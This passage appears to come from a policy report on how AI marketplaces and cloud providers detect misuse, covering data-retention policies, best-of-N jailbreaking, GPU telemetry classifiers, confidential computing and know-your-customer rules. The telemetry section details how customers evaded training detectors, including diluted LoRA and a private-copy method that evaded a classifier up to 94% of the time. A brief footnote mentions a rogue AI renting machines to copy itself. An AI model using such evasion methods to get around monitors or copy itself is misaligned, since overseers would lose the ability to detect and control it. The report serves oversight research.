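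### Why customers objected, and what they won

Much of the criticism in June concerned Anthropic's access to Bedrock data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock's whole value was as a neutral intermediary between businesses and AI developers, and that sharing data with Anthropic destroyed that value. Companies would have to amend their privacy contracts and list Anthropic as another firm handling their customers' data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quoted a German practitioner who called the requirement a "deal breaker" and a health-care customer who could not legally share patient data with Anthropic without a further agreement.

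Farris also worried that American authorities could use the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data held by American companies, to get the records from Anthropic. This objection is weaker, because AWS is an American company too. The complaint about notice was stronger, because AWS introduced the data-sharing setting at the same time as the model. Anyone with the right key could switch it on for a whole account before the security staff knew it existed. Farris said AWS had not yet published its instructions for blocking the change.

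Foundry's customers had similar concerns, because Anthropic runs Claude there and its automated safeguards can send flagged material to Anthropic's reviewers. According to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry*, a large Dutch bank would not allow Claude through Foundry, partly because customers could not confine processing to Europe. According to a Reuters report summarized in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, Microsoft also limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the data retention rules.

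These comments come from only a few practitioners, but Anthropic later confirmed that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the policy difficult. In September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers and the three hyperscalers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers will be able to keep the 30 days of records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will search the records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and send any flags to the customer's own staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the records.

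Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention. AWS does this by adding `none` to the modes that Fable 5 accepts from the customer's account, so the request it blocked in the earlier example would go through. AWS plans to end the arrangement on December 31, 2026.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, noted that the change followed OpenAI's adoption of zero data retention, so competition may have played a part. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic still requires 30 days' retention for everyone who has not qualified for an exemption. The exemption covers only a company's internal applications, unless Anthropic has agreed terms for a particular product. Anthropic continues to check exempt customers' requests with real-time classifiers and can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses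 it.

The new system should work well against a rogue employee or someone with a stolen key, because the company that receives the flag is a victim and has reason to act. It would work badly if the company itself were the abuser, since the flags would go to the people responsible. Anthropic is presumably relying on its choice of customers to avoid that situation.

The temporary exemption is riskier in one respect, because until the end of the year it lets some enterprise customers use Fable without leaving any records that could be checked for abnormal behavior. Anthropic says that criminals have stolen enterprise customers' credentials, and that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for that behavior.

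### Misuse that one request does not reveal

Some attacks are visible only when someone compares many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. A filter that judges each version separately might stop 299 of them and miss the 300th. The run of near-identical prompts is much easier to recognize, if the company keeps the prompts or at least counts the refusals.

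Other projects contain no obviously forbidden request. An extortion gang might ask a model to list the software on a company's network, explain a recent flaw in one of the programs, write a script that copies files, and draft a stern letter about a payment. A security consultant or an office manager could ask for any of these. Anthropic cites extortion and state-sponsored espionage as examples of misuse that its classifiers can find only by looking across many requests.

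A gang can also spread the work over several accounts so that none of them looks suspicious. To detect this, the provider has to compare customers, and privacy rules make that harder. Microsoft separates the material it stores for human review by customer resource and by region. Under its addendum, Google can combine data only to ensure safe use of the model in the project that accepted the terms, which may not cover a search across unrelated customers. Anthropic's new system will leave each participating company's records in that company's own storage, and Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how the software would connect two customers' traffic.

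Abuse is even harder to detect when the gang spreads its work over several clouds. Suppose it uses Fable 5.2 on both Bedrock and Foundry. Anthropic runs the model on Foundry and can examine what happens there, but AWS keeps the Bedrock records to itself, so each company would have only part of the evidence. Under the June rules, Anthropic could have examined both sets of records, so the change that reassured Bedrock's customers probably also made this kind of abuse harder to detect. AWS and Anthropic could still warn each other about a suspicious customer, but their published rules for these models describe no routine way to do so.

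Marketplaces have one advantage over individual developers because they sell models from several companies. If the gang used Claude for one task and GPT for another, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would see the whole plan from its own model's traffic. Google might, because it logs everything sent to both companies' most capable models. AWS would see less of it, because it keeps all Fable traffic but only the flagged traffic to OpenAI's models.

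The gang could avoid most of this scrutiny by using a slightly weaker model. Opus 4.8 on Bedrock leaves no record for abuse detection in any mode, so AWS would have to recognize the abuse as it happened. The gang might also avoid detection by spreading its requests over several months, which would outlast a 30-day retention window unless an early request raised a flag and the company kept the material longer, as Anthropic sometimes does.

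## What can a cloud provider see of a model run on rented GPUs?

Suppose the extortion gang from the previous section gives up on model marketplaces, downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server with eight GPUs. The gang now operates the software that feeds prompts to the chips, so the cloud provider has no filter and no prompt logs. The provider can still bill the gang, meter its traffic and measure how hard the machine is working. These signals are good for detecting very large jobs, and some can distinguish training a model from running one, but they reveal much less about what the model is doing for its user.

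### What the provider records, and what it agrees not to read

In 2024, Heim and colleagues used published privacy policies and interviews with six companies to work out which signals providers collect. The table follows their account and adds to it from the newer experiments described below.

| Signal | What it reveals | Does the provider have it? | How a customer could disguise it |
|---|---|---|---|
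| Account and payment details | Who claims to be renting | Yes | False names, stolen cards |
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes, for billing | Very hard at one provider, but the customer can split the work among several |
| Traffic in and out of the data center | Whether outsiders are using the machines, and whether machines elsewhere are taking part | Yes, at least the volume | Delay, pad or bundle the messages |
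| Traffic between machines | Which machines are working on the same job | Often, to keep the service healthy | Rearrange the job, which slows it down |
| Power draw | Roughly how hard the machines are working | Often, for the same reason | Change the job, which slows it down |
| GPU utilization and memory use | Whether the chips are training a model, running one or doing something else | Some providers do, and others could with existing tools | Change the job, or use confidential computing |
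| Code, weights, prompts and answers | Which model is running, and what for | Not normally | Encryption, confidential computing |

Contracts explain much of the difference between the last row of the table and the others. Providers generally promise not to look at customers' data unless the customer agrees, the law requires it or they must do so to keep their systems working. These promises restrict routine monitoring more than they restrict investigations. Google, for example, may review a customer's data during an investigation. But a provider first needs a reason to investigate, and with rented GPUs that reason will often have to come from a victim, the police or the outward signals in the table. Even then, a provider may prefer not to look at the customer's data. Microsoft relied on its own business records when it examined the Israeli military's use of its cloud (covered in a later section).

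Power and utilization readings are less sensitive. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to explain in their terms of service how they collect, store and use them, but expected this to fit easily within providers' existing policies for sensitive data.

### Large training runs stand out, and small deployments don't

The simplest signal, the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use, is also one of the hardest to fake. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a US executive order required developers to report to the government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run needs:

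10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

The customer would have to keep about 32,000 chips running continuously to finish in 90 days. Heim and colleagues' own estimate was higher, at around 60,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days, or 130 million chip-hours. Few customers worldwide rent that many chips, and a provider can identify them from its invoices.

The gang's eight GPUs use 192 chip-hours a day, so the server would take about 990 years to use as many chip-hours as the training run. It could still do a lot of harm in an afternoon. At 2,000 tokens a second, it could write more than a million 150-token messages a day, and its bill would look like that of a small company with a customer-service chatbot.

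A developer could try to hide a large run by splitting it among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a legal threshold. Splitting the run among four providers would still leave each with about 17 million chip-hours, which is hard to overlook, but the providers would have to compare records to find the total.

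A provider can also learn something about a deployment from its chip-hours if the deployment is large enough. The more computing a customer devotes to inference, the more copies of the model it can run, or the faster it can run them. A provider might reasonably ask an unknown customer why it needs 10,000 GPUs for inference, but it would have no such reason to question the gang.

### Telling training from inference

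A bill shows how much computing a customer could have done, but not what kind. Researchers have therefore tried to classify jobs by how they use the hardware. In training, the software runs data through the model (the forward pass), calculates how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass) and then adjusts the weights (the optimizer update). Inference needs only the forward pass, so training and inference use a chip's memory and circuits in different patterns over time.

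Heim and colleagues cited earlier classifiers that recognized AI jobs across ten types of model with 95% accuracy, using a collection of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT. But they noted that researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use. They thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

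In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) also considered customers who cheat. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-center chip. The jobs included 867 training runs, 352 inference runs, and 185 other workloads such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the GPU already provides, including its power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many simple decision trees, to classify whether each 30-second stretch came from a training job.

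The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not seen before. It mistook other work for training about 3% of the time, which would still be a problem at a large provider. If 100,000 GPUs were all doing legitimate inference, about 3,000 might look like training at any moment. A provider can set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but will then miss more real training.

About half of the training runs were disguised. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and retrained the classifier to recognize them. The table shows the share of disguised training that the classifier detected. For the last column, the classifier was trained on other disguises but not on the one being tested.

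| Disguise | Classifier trained only on undisguised jobs | Classifier trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Varying how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Hiding training among inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining several tricks on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 100% |
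| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier itself | Not tested | 43–87% |

A classifier is therefore easy to fool if it was trained without examples of evasion, but training it on several evasion tactics makes it much harder to fool with a new one. The exception is when the user has studied the classifier. In one such case, the user ran a private copy of the classifier, trained a model only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%, and switched to other work when the estimate rose. Such tactics evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time, but it caught all of them after retraining.

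Diluted LoRA, which hides short bursts of training among long stretches of inference, was the hardest disguise to detect. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The difficulty of detecting diluted LoRA matters for misuse because LoRA can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests, using little compute.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried a sensor that the customer's software can't influence, a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The probe took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Using 930 recordings, which covered 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI tasks, they built a classifier that separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

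They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the fourth, diluted LoRA. Adding a rule that flags the brief, deep dip in power during an optimizer update raised this to 98–100%. The researchers designed the rule with diluted LoRA in mind, though, so it may work less well against new disguises.

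These four methods of disguise also slowed training by 28% to 69%. If the same slowdowns applied to the 10²⁶-operation run, it would need roughly 97 to 226 million chip-hours instead of 69 million, so hiding it from the classifier would make it more conspicuous on the bill. But the gang could easily accept such a slowdown, because it might need only a few hours of retraining.

Both experiments were tiny compared with the training runs that regulators worry about. Rahman and Tajdari used about 117 GPU-hours in total and at most eight GPUs at once, while Gargiulo and Kulp tested one GPU. Larger jobs are probably easier to detect, because chips that train a model together exchange data in regular patterns, and Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs. But some modern training, such as reinforcement learning, looks more like inference because the model generates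 many answers before the software adjusts any weights. An honest customer's training may therefore resemble a cheat's diluted training.

### How much work can a power meter rule out?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy will be the hardest thing to disguise, because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. But a power meter measures energy, and the energy needed for one operation isn't fixed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this leaves room for. Their model of a chip's power draw is:

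power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead

Overhead includes cooling and the power an idle machine uses. The customer can change the energy used per operation by changing the number format, the data or the voltage. The same power reading could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

Suppose a customer declares some work and secretly does more. The researchers define β as the most hidden work that the meter can't exclude, divided by what the machine could have done at full speed in the number format of the declared work. Two limits apply, and β is the smaller of them. One comes from energy:

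β ≤ [h × (r_high − r_low) + e] ÷ r_hidden

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least a hidden operation could use. e is the uncertainty about overhead, spread over the machine's full capacity. To cheat, the customer does the declared work with as little energy as possible and uses the energy saved for hidden work, so the total still looks plausible for honest work done less efficiently.

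The other limit comes from time, since the hidden work has to fit into whatever the declared work leaves free:

β ≤ γ × (1 − h)

Here γ is how many times faster the hidden work's number format runs than the declared work's. An Nvidia A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so γ is 2 if the customer declares 16-bit work and hides 8-bit work. If the declared work takes up half the machine's capacity, the time limit alone would allow β = 1, which means as much hidden work as the machine could do in the declared format at full capacity.

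Measurements on A100s gave a worst case of 1.16, so a power meter alone might rule out almost nothing. This figure assumes the customer can push every quantity to its most favorable extreme at once, which may be impossible in practice. But one way of scheduling the work hid at least 0.41 while using the same total energy.

Adding enough checks reduced β to 0.059. One check is to rerun the declared work and measure its energy use, but a cloud provider would need the customer's code and data to do that. Providers also know which chips the customer rented and can often read their utilization, so they don't have to rely on power alone.

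Utilization readings can be faked. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. In an ordinary cloud rental the provider controls the host, so this is less of a problem for the provider than for an outside inspector checking the provider, for example when Google runs Gemini on its own chips.

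Monfared and colleagues propose sending computing puzzles to the GPU and timing the answers. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else, though it doesn't show what. The puzzles also take up time and power that the customer could otherwise use.

### Which model is it, and is it doing harm?

Even a perfect classifier would classify the gang's server the same way as a hospital's, because both are running inference. None of the signals described so far shows which model is running or whether anyone is misusing it. Heim and colleagues therefore considered it infeasible, for now, to block a particular model on rented hardware without looking at the customer's code or data.

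Network traffic may partly reveal which model is running. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten small open-weight models and sent each one a set of 60 prompts 100 times. They recorded only the size, timing and direction of the encrypted packets. A language model usually sends its answer in small pieces as it writes, and each model has a characteristic pace. Using the packet data, a classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

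The same method was less accurate at identifying the type of prompt. Its accuracy was 76.7% across six categories, including mathematics, coding and "adversarial requests", compared with about 17% for random guessing. The researchers presented this as a threat to privacy, but a cloud provider could use the technique too, since all of its customers' traffic crosses its network.

The classifier would work less well against a customer who wanted to hide which model it was running. It was trained on examples from all ten models and only had to choose among them, so it could not correctly identify an eleventh. The researchers also kept the prompt constant when identifying the model, whereas real customers vary their prompts. The gang could hide how fast the model generates text by sending each answer in one piece. If its attack software ran on the same server as the model, the answers might never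 cross the network.

Even if a provider could identify the model, it would learn little about whether the use was harmful, because thousands of legitimate customers may be running the same weights. Knowing the rough category of a prompt wouldn't be enough either. A person or an automated system would have to read the text to judge whether a stern letter about a payment was extortion or ordinary debt collection.

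Providers sometimes look inside rented machines. Google Cloud offers a service that scans a virtual machine's memory for signs of cryptocurrency mining and other malicious programs. It does this through the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into virtual machines. A provider could, in principle, search memory for the weights of a known dangerous model in a similar way, although retraining or compressing the model would change those weights.

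Google designed this service to protect customers from intruders. It runs automatically for organizations on the premium tier of Google's security product, but they can turn it off, as an abusive customer presumably would. According to Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, the service also never processes memory from confidential machines.

### When the provider locks itself out

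Many customers want proof that their cloud provider can't read their data, and providers have two main ways to offer it. One is to build machines that staff can't log in to. AWS says its Nitro servers, which host its rented machines, give employees no way to read a customer's memory. This protects customers from a curious or bribed employee, but they still have to trust AWS, which writes the software and could change it.

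Confidential computing moves more of that trust to the chip. The chip keeps the customer's data in a protected area that the hypervisor can't read, and encrypts data that leaves that area. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement identifying its hardware and the software it is running. The customer checks the attestation before sending its weights or prompts, and can refuse to send them if something is wrong.

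This protection removes some of the signals in the first table. When a customer uses the full confidential mode on an H100, Nvidia disables the chip's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to deduce what the chip is processing. These counters can record data such as the number of operations and memory accesses. Nvidia says a related mode protects whole servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. The gang could therefore run its model on a protected server of the size it already rents.

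The provider would still know who was paying, which chips they were using and for how long. It could measure the amount and timing of the encrypted traffic and the power going into the server. A probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's sits outside the chip, so it might still distinguish training from inference. The provider could also turn the machine off, since confidential computing hides a machine's contents but doesn't guarantee that it keeps running.

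Providers also decide whether to offer confidential computing. On the H100, it is switched on from the hypervisor's host computer, which the provider normally controls, so a provider could offer it only to customers whose identity it had verified. Ansari found that as of May 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or AWS offered it in their hosted-model services, although Google and AWS sold forms of it for rented machines.

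The secrecy also has limits. Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who have broken several kinds of protected hardware, including Nvidia's, in some cases cheaply. Nvidia doesn't claim that its protections stop advanced physical attacks. A cloud provider is better placed than most to attempt one because the machine is in its own building, but it would be attacking its own customer.

### Could a provider inspect a model without reading the customer's data?

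If someone accuses a customer of running a dangerous model, a provider that sees only chip-hours and traffic can only shut down the whole server or leave it running. Some researchers hope the hardware that hides a customer's data could also produce better evidence. Software inside the protected area would examine the model and send out only an agreed result, such as a test score.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how this could work for a safety test. The customer supplies the weights and the inspector supplies the questions, and neither can see what the other supplied. The hardware confirms that the test is running on the right model and releases only the result. The arrangement protects the customer's trade secrets and prevents the customer from training the model on the questions. Developers have built a prototype with existing confidential computing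 technology.

A test like this could show that a model can help make a biological weapon, but not whether the customer has asked it to. Finding that out would require an automated filter that reads the prompts. *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) outlines such a system for hosted models. The system would keep a log only when a very precise filter detected a specific kind of misuse, such as work on pathogens.

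They think it would work best alongside other signals. If the filter raised an alarm just as the customer's computing use jumped, the provider might be justified in reading a few selected logs, unless the activity fitted the known business of a verified customer. They expect this would need advances in confidential computing to work on rented hardware.

A customer could submit a harmless model for testing and then load a different one, so the hardware would have to check the weights every time the model started. Even then, the customer may be able to cheat. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model used little computation to pass one kind of cryptographic proof that inference had taken place.

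The extra encryption could also slow some AI work unacceptably, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). A separate component outside the AI chip might avoid the slowdown, but it might also need access to the chip's memory. The more ambitious designs would require new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that the chips would then take another 4 years to become widespread.

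The privacy objection would remain even if the hardware worked perfectly. Ansari points out that monitoring prompts intrudes on people more than measuring a training run does, because prompts contain what users write. A filter that reports only serious misuse still has to scan everyone's prompts, and it will sometimes report innocent people. A provider or a government could also change what the filter flags, and customers might not be able to tell if the rules were secret. Some businesses rent bare GPUs to avoid this scrutiny, and they could move to a provider that doesn't inspect prompts.

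Heim and colleagues would limit the burden of oversight by applying it only to customers that use very large amounts of computing power. This would spare most businesses and suits rules about training, but it would also exempt a gang that rents eight GPUs.

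## Do cloud providers know who their customers are?

Suspending a customer achieves little if the provider can't recognize that customer when they open another account the same afternoon. Identity also matters before anything goes wrong, because a provider that sees only chip-hours and traffic has to judge a new customer mostly by who it is. The law requires banks to verify who a client is and who owns it, a process known as "know your customer" (KYC), and to report suspicious activity to the government. Most cloud customers face much lighter checks, which mainly establish that someone will pay the bill.

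### What a customer has to show

Customers typically provide an email address, a phone number and a payment card to open an ordinary account with a hyperscaler. Egan and Heim (2023) noted in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that US providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. There still appears to be no such general duty, although sanctions law forbids American companies to serve anyone on certain government lists.

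Renting many GPUs takes longer. New accounts usually start with a low limit on powerful GPUs, sometimes zero, which the customer has to ask the provider to raise. An order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team, which wants to be sure of getting paid. Egan and Heim thought providers might therefore already do something like KYC for their largest customers. The gang's order of eight GPUs is too small for those checks. Some smaller GPU-rental companies also accept cryptocurrency, so the gang might not even need a card.

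The strictest checks apply to restricted models such as Mythos, and Anthropic's terms let it ask Claude customers on Bedrock who they are. But these checks come from the model's developer, and a customer who runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs doesn't go through them.

### Resellers, shell companies and stolen passwords

Even a careful check covers only the party that signs up. Many businesses buy cloud services through a reseller, which may handle the contract and the billing. The provider may then know little about the actual user, even if it knows the reseller well. If the reseller sells to another reseller, two companies separate the provider from the user.

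A provider can verify everything about a shell company and still not know who controls it. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules address this by requiring the names of the company's "beneficial owners". The US definition that Egan and Heim adopted covers anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. If five partners owned 20% each, none would meet the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to work out which of them has substantial control.

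Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make it easier to identify who owns shell companies. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the register. A provider that wants to know who owns a Delaware company now has to rely largely on what the company tells it.

Identity checks don't stop someone from using stolen credentials, even if the provider correctly verified the account holder. The provider can detect this only by monitoring account activity, for example by noticing that a dentist's office has suddenly started renting GPUs at 3 a.m.

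### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require know-your-customer (KYC) checks for customers that use enough computing power to train a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the rule would have applied to only a handful of developers in 2023. The government would review the threshold regularly, since better algorithms might justify lowering it and better defenses might justify raising it.

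The scheme would work in stages:

1. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours into a running total of operations, using figures it already has for billing.
2. It gets a warning when a customer reaches, for example, 50% and then 80% of the threshold.
3. It completes the checks before the customer crosses the threshold, and cuts off access if the customer has crossed it without passing them.
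4. It keeps watching for changes, such as a much larger order than the stated project needs or a pattern of use that doesn't fit its stated purpose.
5. It reports customers that match a "high-risk" profile to the government, and keeps records of whom it served and whom it refused.

The customer would have to provide proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number, and lists of directors and senior managers. For key staff and beneficial owners, the provider would record names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers. It would check these details against official registries. The customer would also describe what it would use the computing for and identify anyone it was subletting to.

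A customer might count as high-risk if it appeared on a sanctions or export-control list, had strong links to a country of concern, wouldn't explain where its money came from, or asked for far more computing power than today's leading models need. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the KYC scheme and could order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that broke the rules.

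In a footnote, Egan and Heim also suggested checking that whoever rents computing power is a genuine legal entity, so that a rogue AI system couldn't rent machines to copy itself onto.

Customers would probably try to stay below the threshold, as some bank customers do. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some people started making several smaller deposits instead, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could divide a training run the size of the threshold equally among three cloud providers. Each provider would see about 33% of the threshold and never receive the first warning.

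To catch a developer that uses several providers, the providers would have to compare customer lists, which might break antitrust law if they are competitors. Egan and Heim wanted official guidance on what providers may share. They also pointed to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This method would miss a developer that used a different shell company at each provider.

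### What US law requires

The United States has been working on similar rules since before ChatGPT was released, but most of them never took effect. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (January 2021) | Tells the Commerce Department to make US infrastructure providers verify and record foreign customers' identities | Apparently still in force, but not yet carried out |
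| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Added reports on foreign customers that train large AI models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed Commerce rule (January 2024) | Would carry out both orders' requirements | No final rule appears to have followed |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would let Commerce control remote use of restricted technology | Passed by the House; not by the Senate |
| Cloud Security Act (June 2026) | Would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced, not law |
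| Commerce rule on remote access (November 2026) | Requires licenses for chips in overseas data centers that rent significant capacity to companies from China and certain other countries | In force since November 19, 2026 |

President Trump issued the 2021 order in the last days of his first term to make it harder for foreign hackers to conceal themselves by renting American servers. Three years later, the Biden administration proposed a rule to carry it out. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, the rule would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to have a formal program for identifying foreign customers. Their foreign resellers would have had to verify customers too, closing one of the gaps described above.

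The proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers' transactions that could result in a large AI model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled ...", as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains. This reporting duty came from the 2023 order, which Trump revoked when he returned to office. The identity checks rest on Trump's own earlier order, so Commerce could presumably still adopt them. The checks wouldn't have covered the gang if it was American, and if it was foreign, it would have had to identify itself but not report what it was running.

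The later measures are about export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for years a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips abroad. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. BIS concluded that providing computing power over the cloud wasn't subject to its export rules because nothing left the data center, and it repeated this view in 2014.

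The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over such rentals. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS control remote access to a technology whose use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. But it doesn't specify the countries, chips or license requirements it would cover, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). BIS would have to decide these in later regulations, along with how carefully a provider must check its customers.

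An earlier version of the bill stalled in the Senate in 2024, and this one could too. As of November, it had passed only the House, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act as letting cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect foreign adversaries of misusing their services. This could help providers that already have suspicions, but it doesn't give providers a reason to look for misuse if they would rather not know about it.

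### The November 2026 rule

Without waiting for Congress, BIS has used its existing power over chip exports to regulate how chips are used after they arrive. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller now needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as coming from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

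Data centers must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. If a data center starts serving customers with such ties after it gets the chips, its owner or operator needs a license. Those already serving them have 90 days to get one, until about February 17, 2027. The license requirement doesn't apply to computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos.

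"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

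At the speed assumed in the previous section, 760 chips would take about ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so they are far too few to train a leading model quickly. The limit is much lower than the one Egan and Heim proposed, and it covers running models as well as training them. It is also easier to apply, because an operator can count the chips it has set aside for a customer instead of adding up months of use. The gang's server has about 1% of the capacity needed to reach the limit.

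Operators may be able to stay under the limit by splitting their chips across sites. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which share work and data as a unified whole. A company with ten unlinked sites might therefore rent out nearly 760 H100s at each without a license. This would be awkward for training one large model but fine for running many copies of a smaller one.

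The rule also appears to leave out data centers in the United States, because it regulates exports and transfers of chips abroad. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Virginia isn't importing chips. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that case, since it concerns a foreign person's use of the technology rather than the chip's movement.

### Did identification fail in the Megaspeed case?

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, shows the uses and limits of identity checks. According to Tang, it sells computing power to Chinese companies using chips in data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips into China, which would violate US export controls. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

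Megaspeed presumably knew that its customers were Chinese, and US export controls generally allowed it to rent to them. Better checks would have produced a more accurate list of customers, but nobody would have had to turn them away. The November rule gives the data center a reason to ask who its customers are and a license that it can lose if it gets the answer wrong.

The suspected diversion is a better but less encouraging test. Nvidia knew which company was buying its chips, but a buyer's name can't show where the chips are a year later. If the suspicions are correct, the weak point was an intermediary with a commercial reason to hide the chips' final destination. The November rule still depends on such intermediaries, because overseas data centers have to investigate their own paying customers.

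An earlier rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), relies even more heavily on buyers. It replaced a presumption against selling certain chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review. One condition is that the final recipient use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A company in China would then be responsible for refusing customers that the US government distrusts, including any linked to the Chinese military.

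### Other countries' rules

Neither the EU nor the UK appears to require anything like Egan and Heim's scheme. The EU's AI Act sets a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the duties it triggers fall on the developer. The UK relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing. Ansari notes that both approaches depend on developers to report how much computing they used, with no independent technical check. A cloud provider's customer records could provide that check.

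China has stricter identity rules, though not because of AI safety. Its Cybersecurity Law requires companies to collect users' real identities for many network services, and Chinese cloud providers generally ask for an identity document or a business license before renting out servers in mainland China. This shows that a large cloud industry can check the identity of every customer. Some people object to such checks because the same records help the Chinese government find its critics.

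### Why inference is a poor fit

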